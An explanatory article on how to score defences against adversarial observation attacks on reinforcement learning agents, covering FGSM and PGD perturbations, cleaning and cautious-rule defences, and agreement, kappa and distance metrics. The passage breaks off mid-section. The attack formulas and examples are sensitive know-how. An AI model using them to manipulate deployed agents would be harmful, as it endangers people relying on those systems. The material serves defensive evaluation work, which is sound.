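# Measuring whether a defence restores the original decision in reinforcement learning: action agreement, reversed attacks and the gap to clean reward

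## How an attack changes an agent's action and how a defence tries to restore it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Researchers have used it to train agents to play video games, control simulated robots and drive cars. In most of these systems a neural network picks the action, and a tiny, well-chosen change to the network's input can produce a quite different output. An attacker who can slightly alter what a trained agent observes can therefore change what it does. A defence tries to undo the effect on the agent's actions. Researchers measure a defence's success in several ways, some comparing actions and others comparing reward, and the results do not always agree.

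### An agent playing Breakout

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The Farama Foundation's *Breakout* page, part of the documentation for a widely used research version of the Atari games, lists four actions: NOOP (do nothing), FIRE (serve the ball), RIGHT and LEFT. The player scores points by breaking bricks and has five lives. An *episode* is one full game, from the first serve to the loss of the last life.

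The *state* is the true situation inside the game program, including where the ball is, how fast it is moving and which bricks are left. The agent receives only an *observation*, here the picture on the screen. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) reduced each picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels and gave their network the last four pictures, because a single picture does not show which way the ball is moving. The network therefore bases each decision on 28,224 pixel values.

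A *policy* is the rule that turns an observation into an action. At every step the agent applies its policy, the game moves on, and the agent receives a *reward*, in this case the change in score. The reward for a good move can arrive late, because a ball that the paddle returns now may not reach a brick for many steps. Agents therefore learn to maximise the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

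$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a brick that breaks ten steps from now counts about 0.90 times as much as one that breaks now.

The *action value*, or *Q-value*, of an action is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues outputs a Q-value for each action, and the policy selects the action with the highest Q-value. Other training methods produce a network that outputs a probability for each action. In comparisons involving these networks, "the action" usually means the most probable one.

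Q-values and final scores are on different scales, so a drop of 0.5 in a Q-value does not correspond to a specific number of points lost. During training, Mnih and colleagues counted every positive reward as 1, however many points a brick was worth. Researchers also generally report an episode's total score without the discount used in Q-values.

### Altering the picture and leaving the game alone

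Suppose the ball is falling to the right of the paddle and a DQN gives these scores (invented for illustration): NOOP 4.6, FIRE 4.5, RIGHT 5.2, LEFT 4.1. The agent moves right. NOOP and FIRE score almost the same because, with the ball already in play, neither moves the paddle.

Now an attacker alters the frame before it reaches the network, shifting every pixel by at most 1% of the range from black to white. A person would notice little or nothing. The network's scores become NOOP 4.5, FIRE 4.3, RIGHT 4.4, LEFT 4.7, and the agent moves left, away from the ball.

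*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard formal description of an attack on an agent's observations. The agent picks its action from an altered observation, but the environment's next state depends on the true state and that action. The attacker can therefore do harm only through the actions the agent picks.

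*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the effect on a DQN playing Pong, the Atari version of table tennis. In one example, the alteration is so small that rounding to 8 bits makes the original and altered images identical, yet without that rounding the action with the highest Q-value changes to one that misses the ball.

The usual explanation for why such small changes matter is that their effects add up across many pixels. It comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* pixels, with weights of average size *m*. If the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by ε × *m* × *n*. With 28,224 inputs, ε = 0.01 and *m* = 0.006, it falls by about 1.7. If the score is RIGHT's lead over LEFT, which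 was 1.1 in the example, that is enough to put LEFT ahead. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave enough like them over short distances for the same attack to work.

### One step or many: FGSM and PGD

The *perturbation budget*, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an observation. In most work, this means that no pixel may change by more than ε. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change across the picture, which lets the attacker alter a few pixels a lot. On Pong, the best use of that budget was to draw a fake ball below the real one. A value of ε therefore means little without the rule for measuring it and the scale of the pixels. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white.

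Goodfellow and colleagues turned their explanation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here *x* is the observation, θ is the network's weights, and *J* is a loss that grows as the network's output moves away from the answer *y*. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* shows which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. FGSM uses only the direction and changes every pixel by ε in a single step.

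For an image classifier, *y* is the correct label. A game has no correct labels, so Huang and colleagues set *y* to the action the policy ranks highest, assuming that a well-trained policy is usually right. They also had to convert the DQN's scores into probabilities with the softmax function, because simply picking the highest score gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere. In the Breakout example, the attack lowers the probability of RIGHT from 0.42 to 0.23.

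This formula has no reward term. It pushes the network away from its preferred action but does not determine which action replaces it or how much reward the agent loses as a result. An attack of this kind can therefore change every decision it targets and still do little to make the agent lose the game.

FGSM treats the loss as a straight slope over the whole distance ε, which is only roughly true. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test for image classifiers. Each step is

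$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π<sub>ε</sub>, the projection, pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to within ε of its original value. Take a pixel that starts at 0.500, with a budget of 0.010 and steps of 0.004. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the pixel goes to 0.504, then 0.508, then 0.512, which the projection cuts to 0.510. Attackers often run PGD from several random starting points inside the budget and keep the best result.

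Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their evidence is that 100,000 restarts on a given image ended at very similar losses. This is good evidence about an image classifier's loss, but it doesn't show that PGD finds the alteration that reduces an agent's reward the most.

Both methods need the network's weights, although Huang and colleagues also computed alterations on one agent and used them on another, with less effect. Some attackers instead train a second agent to carry out the attack. In an *adaptive attack*, the designer knows the defence and works around it.

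### Three ways to defend

Some defences clean the observation before the policy acts on it. In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) work with simulated robots. They keep the weights of the *original policy* (the trained agent before any defence was added) and put two networks in front of it, a detector and a denoiser. The detector is trained to reproduce observations from normal operation. If its reproduction differs from the incoming observation by more than a set threshold, the denoiser estimates the true observation from the recent history, and the policy acts on that estimate. Otherwise, the policy receives the observation unchanged. To train the denoiser, the team recorded ordinary runs, attacked the recordings, and taught the network to map each attacked observation back to the true one.

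Cleaning can also take place inside the network. *BARReL* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) gives an Atari agent an attention module, a small component that learns which regions of the picture matter for the decision. The defence multiplies the activations of an early layer by the module's attention map, which shrinks low-attention regions towards zero, along with whatever the attacker added there. Anything the attacker added to the important regions mostly stays, and the map may also be wrong because it comes from the attacked picture. The stated goal is still to bring the policy on the altered observation close to the original policy on the unaltered one.

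A different approach is to train the policy to be stable. In adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues formalised for classifiers, the designer searches for the worst alteration within the budget and trains the network to do well on it. Zhang and colleagues add a training penalty that grows with the difference between the agent's action probabilities on a true state and on altered versions of that state. Both methods produce a new policy that should act the same with and without the attacker, but it need not act as the old policy did. For example, it may have learned to play Breakout in a different style.

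The remaining approach keeps the Q-values and changes how the agent uses them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from the fact that, if the attacker's budget is ε, the true observation must lie within ε of the one that arrived. The agent works out a lower bound on each action's Q-value over that whole range and takes the action whose bound is highest:

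$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_{s \,\in\, B(s_{\text{adv}},\, \varepsilon)} Q(s, a)$$

Here *s*<sub>adv</sub> is the observation that arrived and *B* is the set of everything within ε of it. This rule is meant to avoid bad outcomes, and the safest action is often not the one the agent would have taken if it had seen the true state. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh and Sun, 2026) studies a version that also uses the agent's history to narrow this set, and notes that it can be too cautious when there is no attack.

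*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses a finer classification with five groups: adversarial training, competitive training against an opponent, robust learning, detection and distillation (training a second network to imitate the first). Most of these train a more stable policy. Detection belongs with cleaning only when a denoiser or similar step follows it, because an alarm alone does not determine which action the agent should take.

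Cleaning is the only one of the three approaches that aims directly to recover the original action. A low rate of matching actions therefore means that a denoiser has failed, whereas a cautious rule or a retrained policy may have failed or may be working as intended.

### The clean, attacked and defended actions

An evaluator scores any of these defences by comparing up to three actions at the same step of the game. The *clean action* is the one the reference policy picks on the unaltered observation. The *attacked action* is the one picked on the altered observation with no defence running. The *defended action* is the one picked on the altered observation with the defence running. The table continues the Breakout example, again with invented numbers, for a cleaning defence and a cautious rule.

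| | Unaltered observation, defence off | Altered observation, defence off | Altered observation, cleaning on | Altered observation, cautious rule on (lower bounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOOP | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.6 | **3.9** |
| FIRE | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| RIGHT | **5.2** | 4.4 | **4.9** | 3.5 |
| LEFT | 4.1 | **4.7** | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Action | RIGHT (clean) | LEFT (attacked) | RIGHT (defended) | NOOP (defended) |

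The attack succeeded because it changed the agent's action from RIGHT to LEFT. Cleaning restored RIGHT, but with a lead of only 0.3, down from 0.6 before the attack. The cautious rule moved the agent away from LEFT but did not return it to RIGHT.

For defences that use cleaning or cautious rules, the natural reference policy is the original policy with the defence off. If the defence retrains the policy, the evaluator has to choose between comparing the new policy with itself, with and without the attack, to measure its stability, and comparing it with the old policy to measure whether the old decisions survived. A perfectly stable policy can still do badly on the second measure.

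Although all three actions belong to the same step, the agent can carry out only one of them, and the game continues from there. If the cautious agent stays put, the next clean action is what the original policy would do from that position, which an undisturbed game might never have reached.

Scores built on this comparison measure whether the defence restored the original decision. To find out whether it also restored the reward, the evaluator has to play whole episodes and compare the totals. If the defended action equals the clean action at every step, the game unfolds as it would have with no attacker, given the same random events, and the agent earns the same score. Otherwise, the effect on reward depends largely on when the mismatches occur. Choosing NOOP over RIGHT may do no harm while the ball is high on the screen and the paddle has time to catch up, but it loses a life when the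 ball is about to pass the paddle.

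## Counting how often the defended action matches the original: top-1 and top-2 agreement

The most direct score for a defence is its *top-1 agreement*, the share of steps at which the defended action equals the clean action. Over *N* steps it is

$$A_1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[a_t^{\text{defended}} = a_t^{\text{clean}}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two actions are the same and 0 when they differ. If the ball in Breakout is falling to the right and the original action is RIGHT, a defended action of RIGHT scores 1, and NOOP, FIRE and LEFT all score 0.

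*Top-k agreement* is more lenient. The defended action only has to be among the *k* actions that the reference policy scores highest on the unaltered observation:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[a_t^{\text{defended}} \in \text{Top}_k\left(s_t\right)\right]$$

Raising *k* can only raise the score, and at *k* = 4 every Breakout agent gets 100% because the game has only four actions. With so few actions, there is little reason to go beyond *k* = 2.

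Researchers in neighbouring fields use the same count. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) uses it to measure how often a "student" network that learns to copy a "teacher" gives an image the same top label. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), which studies how an agent's choices shift during training, uses the complement, the fraction of states in which the top action changes.

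To measure agreement, an evaluator repeats the following at every step of the game:

1. Give the unaltered observation to the reference policy, and record the clean action and the policy's score for every action.
2. Let the attacker alter the observation within the perturbation budget.
3. Record the attacked action and the defended action, both on that same altered observation.
4. Carry out one of the three actions, according to a rule fixed in advance, and move to the next step.

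The formula does not include the attacked action, but the rate at which that action matches the original is the baseline for judging a defence. On a small navigation task, Venkatesh and Sun found that a ten-step PGD attack changed the agent's top action on 28% of the states it visited. An undefended agent would therefore score 72% against that attack, so a defence that scored 75% would have achieved very little.

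Two details of the procedure are easy to get wrong. If a defence uses memory, as the denoiser of Xiong and colleagues does, then in step 3 that memory has to hold the observations the agent received, including any attacked ones. Otherwise the defence gets information it would not have in use. The evaluator also has to break ties the same way every time, because otherwise two actions with identical scores can produce a mismatch when nothing has changed.

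### Which policy, which states and which action

The same defence can get quite different agreement scores depending on the reference policy. Suppose a designer retrains the agent, and the new policy picks the original policy's action on 90% of steps when there is no attacker. An attacker then changes the new policy's action on 5% of steps. The attacked agent agrees with the new policy's unattacked actions on 95% of steps, but its agreement with the original policy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. It is 85% if the attacker changes only actions that matched the original policy's, and 95% if every change restores the original policy's action.

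A retrained policy is unlikely to choose the same action as the original 100% of the time, even if nothing is wrong with it. Stanton and colleagues trained students to imitate teachers with exactly the same architecture. A small network trained on handwritten digits reached over 99% agreement, but a larger one trained on a harder set of photographs fell far short of that, however many extra images the team added. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) likewise found that agreement always fell short of 100%. Those students were trained to copy their teachers, whereas a policy retrained for robustness usually isn't trained to copy the original. A policy that always chose the original's action could also never earn more reward than the original.

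The choice of states matters as much as the choice of reference. One option is to let the original policy play undisturbed, alter a copy of each observation, and record the action the defended agent would take. This comparison is fair because every defence faces the same states. But a defended agent that makes mistakes soon reaches states the original policy never visits, and it may do worse there. To measure this, the evaluator has to let the defended agent play under attack and compare its action in each state with the one the original policy would choose from the unaltered observation.

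That second option also has a weakness, because an agent that stays in one easy part of the game might agree with the original policy on nearly every action there. *RevengeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which an AI system reconstructs a hidden game-playing program from its behaviour, takes its states from games that the hidden program plays, because a poor copy could otherwise score well by visiting only states where the right action is easy to infer.

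*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), which compares reinforcement learning policies, pools states from the play of both policies. Pooling can go wrong when episodes differ in length. In Venkatesh and Sun's five-by-five grid, an ordinary agent reaches the goal in three or four moves. An agent using the cautious rule, with no attacker present, wandered until the 1,000-step limit in 69.7% of episodes. If every step has equal weight, one of those episodes counts for more than 250 of the ordinary agent's. *Auditability Is Not One Property* therefore also reports an estimate that balances the episodes. Reporting the two sources of states separately would be safer still.

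The last choice concerns policies that output probabilities. Some agents draw their action at random from those probabilities, and then even an undisturbed policy disagrees with itself. Converting the clean Breakout scores with the softmax function gives probabilities of 0.42 for RIGHT, 0.23 for NOOP, 0.21 for FIRE and 0.14 for LEFT. Two independent draws match with probability

$$0.42^2 + 0.23^2 + 0.21^2 + 0.14^2 \approx 0.29$$

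so the policy's top-1 agreement with itself is 29%. Comparing only the highest-scoring actions removes this noise, at the cost of evaluating a slightly different policy from the one in use.

Alternatively, the evaluator can compare the probabilities themselves. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* uses the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$D_{TV}(\pi, \pi') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \left|\pi(a|s) - \pi'(a|s)\right|$$

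It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common. Zhang and colleagues point out that for an agent that always takes its top action, the value is 0 if that action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The average value over all steps is then 1 − *A*₁.

For other agents the two scores can diverge sharply. Take a game with two actions. If an alteration moves the probabilities from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.51 and 0.49, the total variation is 0.39, and the top action is still the same. If it moves them from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the total variation is only 0.02, and the top action changes. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, ran into this when designing attacks that alter as little as a single pixel. Maximising the distance between the two sets of probabilities did not guarantee a different action, so they used the lead of the strongest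 rival over the clean action *o*:

$$\tilde{D} = \max_{j \neq o} \pi(j\,|\,s+\delta) - \pi(o\,|\,s+\delta)$$

Here *s* + δ is the altered observation. If the result is positive, the top action has changed. An evaluator can record the same quantity with the defence on, to see whether the actions matched by a wide or narrow margin.

### Agreement by chance and agreement by competence

A defence that ignores the screen can still have high agreement if the agent usually picks the same action. Suppose that a Breakout agent picks NOOP on 70% of steps, RIGHT and LEFT on 14% each, and FIRE on 2%. A defence that always outputs NOOP would match the clean action 70% of the time, compared with 25% if the four actions were equally common.

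*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960 to compare two human raters, handles this by computing expected agreement from how often each side uses each action:

$$p_e = \sum_a p_{\text{clean}}(a)\, p_{\text{defended}}(a), \qquad \kappa = \frac{A_1 - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than the action frequencies alone would produce. For the defence that always outputs NOOP, *p*ₑ is 0.70 and kappa is 0. A defence with the same action frequencies as the original policy and 80% agreement has a *p*ₑ of 0.70² + 0.14² + 0.14² + 0.02² ≈ 0.53, which gives a kappa of 0.57. Assuming a *p*ₑ of 0.25 would have given 0.73.

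The correction for chance also applies to top-2 agreement. For each action, the evaluator multiplies the share of steps on which the defended agent picks it by the share on which it is in the clean top two. The sum of these products is the agreement expected by chance. If NOOP is in the clean top two on 90% of steps, an agent that always chooses NOOP gets 90% top-2 agreement, all of it by chance.

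Kappa is undefined when both policies choose the same single action at every step, because its denominator is then zero. More importantly, kappa removes only the agreement expected from how often each policy chooses each action overall. Two competent players will both move right when the ball is falling to the right, even if neither has copied the other, and kappa does not remove that agreement.

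Stanton and colleagues illustrate this with three independently trained image classifiers with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of images, because the weakest is right on 55% and the strongest is wrong on only 5%. The middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%, even though the middle one is no more a copy of the strongest than the weakest is.

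As a control, they train a second student by the same method from a different teacher, and measure how well it agrees with the first teacher. Only the difference between the two students' scores is evidence of copying. A similar control for a defence would train a second agent from a different random start, give it the same defence, and compare its actions under attack with the first agent's original actions. If the first defended agent matches those original actions on 80% of steps and the second matches them on 77%, most of the 80% comes from both agents having learned to play.

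### Why 10,000 steps are not 10,000 samples

Evaluators can easily collect many steps because an agent makes many decisions per game, but neighbouring steps are nearly the same. A Breakout agent receives the last four frames, so two consecutive decisions share three of them. If the defence fails once while the ball is in the top left corner, it will probably fail again a moment later.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If every episode has *m* steps and the correlation between matches in the same episode is ρ, the number of steps is worth only

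$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten episodes of 1,000 steps and a correlation of just 0.05, the 10,000 steps are worth about 196. At 80% agreement, the 95% margin of error grows from 0.8 percentage points to 5.6. Two defences that score 80% and 83% would look clearly different under the naive calculation, and nobody could tell them apart under the correct one.

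The usual solution is to treat the episode as the unit. In a *bootstrap*, the evaluator draws episodes at random with replacement, recomputes the agreement, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. *Auditability Is Not One Property* does this with its agreement scores. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026), which trains robot policies to imitate a demonstrator, first keeps each time step with a probability of only 0.005, which gave 576 states from 600 test problems, and then resamples whole problems 1,000 times. No resampling method can make up for a lack of episodes.

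The robot study dropped the 69 states where queries to the demonstrator failed. This is reasonable when the failures are unrelated to the policy being scored. But if a defence sometimes fails to return an action, dropping those steps would inflate its agreement score. *RevengeBench* gives a missing or invalid action the largest possible distance, which is the better approach for scoring a defence.

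### Agreement when nobody is attacking

A defence can also change the agent's decisions when there is no attack. A detector may raise a false alarm, or a denoiser may blur away a small object such as a ball. *Clean-input agreement* is how often the agent still picks the original policy's action when the defence is on and the observation is unaltered. With the defence off, the score is 100% by definition.

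Venkatesh and Sun's grid is an extreme example of the cautious rule failing. The agent loses 1 point for each move, earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 10 for hitting a bomb. With no attacker, an ordinary agent averaged 7.35 points, while an agent using the cautious rule scored −687. The cautious agent observed its true position but couldn't know the observation was accurate, so it still considered 3.64 positions possible on average. Near the bomb, an action that is safe from all of those positions may make no progress toward the goal. When the same agent simply took the action with the highest learned value, its median score was 7.09, so on a typical run the failure came from the cautious rule rather than the learned values.

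These figures are rewards, and Venkatesh and Sun do not report how often the actions agree on clean inputs. But an unattacked agent in a game with fixed rules can lose points only by choosing different actions, so agreement must have been poor in at least some important states. The cautious rule does not always reduce reward. On a continuous version of the grid, it earned 3.67 points against 4.51 for always choosing the highest-scoring action, but in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, it earned the maximum of 500 on every run. Venkatesh and Sun suggest using the cautious rule only when many positions remain possible or the top actions have similar scores.

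How much clean-input agreement matters depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker is active on a fraction *f* of steps, overall agreement is

$$A = f \cdot A_{\text{attacked}} + (1-f) \cdot A_{\text{clean input}}$$

Suppose the defence gives 90% agreement under attack and 95% on clean input, while the undefended agent gets 20% and 100%. The defence improves overall agreement only if more than about 6.7% of observations are under attack. If attacks are rarer than that, it changes more decisions than it restores. It may still be worth using, since the decisions it restores may be the important ones, but agreement under attack does not measure how many clean decisions the defence changes.

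### Three different scores called "top-2"

"Top-2 agreement" can refer to three different tests. In the first, the defended action must be one of the two highest-scoring actions on the clean observation. Bykovets and colleagues use this test for one of their scores and get higher results than for exact matches. In the second, the clean action must be one of the defended agent's two highest-scoring actions. The third and most lenient test requires only that the two pairs have an action in common.

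In the Breakout example, the original policy ranks the actions RIGHT, NOOP, FIRE, LEFT on the clean observation. The table shows the results of the three tests for the rankings from the earlier example and for a new case, a denoiser that almost works.

| Ranking on the altered observation | Defended action in clean top two? | Clean action in defended top two? | Do the pairs overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|
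| Cleaning on: RIGHT, NOOP, FIRE, LEFT | yes | yes | yes |
| Cautious rule on: NOOP, FIRE, RIGHT, LEFT | yes | no | yes |
| Weak denoiser on: LEFT, RIGHT, NOOP, FIRE | no | yes | yes |
| No defence: LEFT, NOOP, RIGHT, FIRE | no | no | yes |

In the bottom row, nothing stops the attack. The agent moves away from the ball, the action that the original policy ranked last, but it still passes the overlap test because NOOP is in both pairs. A defence that ranked the four actions at random would pass this test five times out of six.

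There is a precedent for comparing sets of actions. *Optimality-based Analysis of XCSF Compaction in Discrete Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which evaluates a rule-learning method, counts a policy as correct in a state if at least one action it recommends is optimal. If moving down and moving right are both optimal, a policy that recommends only moving right is correct. Unlike that optimal set, which contains only actions that tie for best, a top-two pair always includes a second action, however bad it is.

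Checking whether the clean action is in the defended top two helps with diagnosis. A high score suggests that the defence has nearly recovered the decision and that a small improvement might be enough. But the agent carries out only its first choice, and the weak denoiser in the table still loses the ball. The name "top-2 agreement" is best used for checking whether the defended action is in the clean top two, because only that version evaluates the action the agent takes.

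### When a second choice is harmless

Top-2 agreement rests on the idea that the original policy's second choice is nearly as good as its first. The *action gap* shows whether that is so. It is the difference in expected future reward between the best and the second-best action in a state:

$$\Delta(s) = Q(s, a_{1}) - Q(s, a_{2})$$

Compare a state where the four actions have scores of 10, 9.9, 2 and 0 with one where they have scores of 10, 2, 1.9 and 0. If the scores are accurate, each action costs the agent the following amount of future reward:

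| Scores on the clean observation | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.9, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 8 | 10 |
| 10, 2, 1.9, 0 | 0 | 8 | 8.1 | 10 |

If the top two actions score 10 and 9.9, the action gap is 0.1 and the second choice is practically as good as the first, so top-1 agreement is too harsh when it counts the second choice as a complete failure. If they score 10 and 2, the gap is 8 and the second choice loses most of the reward, but top-2 agreement wrongly counts it as a success. It then counts a third choice scoring 1.9 as a failure, even though that choice is only 0.1 worse than the second.

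An evaluator who has recorded all the scores can avoid both errors by reporting the average loss in Q-value from taking the defended action, *Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>1</sub>) − *Q*(*s*, *a*<sub>defended</sub>), next to the two agreement scores. A small loss that is harmless once may do harm when repeated a hundred times in a row, and Q-values assume good play afterwards, which a continuing attack may prevent. A policy network's probabilities cannot replace Q-values in this calculation, because they do not estimate the reward an action will bring.

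On Venkatesh and Sun's continuous grid, the attack that changed the action on 28% of visited states lowered the undefended agent's average reward only from 4.08 to 4.06, so most of those changes did no damage. Small gaps would explain this result, but Venkatesh and Sun do not report the gaps, so this explanation is an inference.

All of this assumes that the scores of the lower-ranked actions mean something, and adversarial training may undermine that. Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, compared ordinary DQN-type agents on Atari games with agents trained by the method of Zhang and colleagues. She made each agent take its own second choice in a growing fraction of states and measured how much of its score it lost:

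$$P = \frac{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{modified}}}{\text{Score}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Score}_{\text{min}}}$$

Here Score<sub>min</sub> is the lowest score available in the game, so *P* = 1 means the agent lost everything it could. Both kinds of agent scored worse, but the ordinary ones lost less. In the game BankHeist, *P* never exceeded 0.55 for the ordinary agent, even when it took its second-choice action in a large fraction of states. Korkmaz concluded that ordinary agents have better estimates for the actions they do not choose.

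The training method is a plausible explanation. For a DQN, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty computed on the worst alteration within the budget. The penalty falls as the top action's lead over its strongest rival grows, until the lead reaches a small constant. It does not depend on the order of the other actions. Korkmaz suggests that such training emphasises keeping the top action on top over getting the values right.

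However, her experiment is only indirect evidence that the adversarially trained agents misjudged the value of their second choice. It shows that they lost more reward when they took it, but an agent with perfect estimates would also lose heavily if forced to take its second choice in states with large action gaps. A direct test would compare the predicted loss with the actual one. This is easy in small environments, where the true values can be computed exactly. The XCSF study did this and averaged the error over every state and action. In an Atari game, an evaluator could force the second choice once, let the agent play on normally, and average the reward over many repetitions.

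Later work has extended the concern without repeating that experiment. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, cites the earlier finding and tests agents on blurred, rotated, shifted and brightened screens. Adversarially trained agents were more vulnerable than ordinary ones to several of these changes, so high agreement under a pixel-by-pixel attack does not guarantee agreement on a slightly tilted picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that the way training combines errors in the values matters. A small average error can leave the top action easy to change, because an average of 0.01 over 1,000 states allows an error of 10 in one of them. Keeping the worst-case error small prevents this.

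Top-2 agreement is therefore best measured using the original policy's ranking of actions. If the only available reference is an adversarially trained policy, its second choice may be a poor substitute for its first, so top-2 agreement deserves less weight.

### Actions that are quantities

Exact matches are almost impossible when actions are continuous, such as a robot's joint angles or a car's steering angle and speed. If the original agent would have steered 12.0 degrees and the defended agent steers 12.1, top-1 agreement is zero even though the defence has restored the decision for all practical purposes.

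*RevengeBench* sensibly scores a choice such as which direction a snake should turn as a match or a mismatch, because a wrong direction is not meaningfully close to the correct one. For a bet size in poker or a turning rate, it uses a graded distance, so that the correct action with a slightly wrong amount does not count as a complete failure. An evaluator can also set a tolerance, such as two degrees of steering, and count everything inside it as a match. This gives a percentage again, but the percentage depends heavily on the tolerance, so results for several tolerances are more informative than results for one.

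A plain distance needs care with units. An error of 0.1 may be tiny for a speed and enormous for a joint angle. The robot-imitation study *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* divides each dimension *c* by ς<sub>c</sub>, the standard deviation of the demonstrator's actions in that dimension, before taking the root mean square over *T* time steps and *C* dimensions:

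$$d(a, b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{TC}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left(\frac{a_{t,c} - b_{t,c}}{\varsigma_c}\right)^2}$$

In that study, an action is a plan of 32 time steps, each with four joint positions and a suction command. The demonstrator does not always make the same plan in the same state, so a single comparison would be misleading. The study therefore collects 200 of the demonstrator's plans per state and splits them into two sets of 100. It measures how much the learned policy's plans differ from the first set, then how much the second set differs from the first. The second measurement is the demonstrator's own variation, and no imitator should be expected to score much below it. Evaluating a defence for a randomised policy requires the same kind of baseline.

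If the policy outputs a probability distribution over actions, the evaluator can compare distributions directly. The *Kullback-Leibler* or *KL divergence* measures how surprising one distribution's typical actions would be under the other. Many robot policies output a bell curve, with an average action μ and a spread σ. If the spread stays the same and the attack shifts the average by a distance *d*, the formula that Zhang and colleagues give reduces to

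$$D_{KL} = \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A shift of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5 when the spread is 0.1, and 0.02 when the spread is 0.5. The same change in steering therefore looks 25 times as large in the policy with the smaller spread. The divergence has no upper limit. When the spreads differ, it also depends on which distribution comes first, so a report has to state the order.

Total variation stays between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to read, and Zhang and colleagues use it in a bound on how much reward an attack can take away. It breaks down for policies that always output one exact action. Any difference at all, even 0.001 degrees, then gives a distance of 1. Their solution is to add artificial random noise with a spread of σ to both actions and compare the results. For small shifts, the half-sum definition of total variation gives

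$$D_{TV} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{d}{\sigma} \approx 0.40\,\frac{d}{\sigma}$$

Zhang and colleagues give a constant of √(2/π), or about 0.80, which is twice as large because it fits a definition of total variation without the factor of one half. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which definition was used. The choice of σ matters far more, and a total variation figure can't be interpreted without it. A difference of 0.1 between two actions gives a total variation of 0.20 if the evaluator adds noise with σ = 0.2, and 0.99 if σ = 0.02.

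The choice between single actions and whole distributions also matters when designing attacks. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, argue that an attack on one sampled action can leave the policy free to choose a neighbouring action that works just as well. On three simulated driving tasks, they instead pushed the whole distribution away from the original one. In the task of driving to a button, the agent earned 9.1 with no attack, 7.0 under ordinary PGD with 100 steps and 5.4 under their version. They tried four measures of the difference between distributions, including KL divergence. Attacks using the *Bhattacharyya distance*, which is based on how much two distributions overlap, did the most damage. For bell curves with equal spread, this distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence,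 so the two measures can rank alterations differently only when an alteration also changes how widely the policy spreads its actions.

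## Reversed-attack rates: what share of successful attacks a defence undoes

The *reversed-attack rate* is the share of successful attacks for which the defence restores the agent's original action. Top-1 agreement, by contrast, counts every step at which the agent takes its original action, including steps at which the attack would have failed without the defence.

### Five outcomes at each step

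An attack either changes the agent's action or fails to. After a successful attack, the defended action can be the clean action, the attacked action or a third one. After a failed attack, the clean and attacked actions are the same, and the defence either keeps that action or replaces it. Every step therefore falls into one of five groups:

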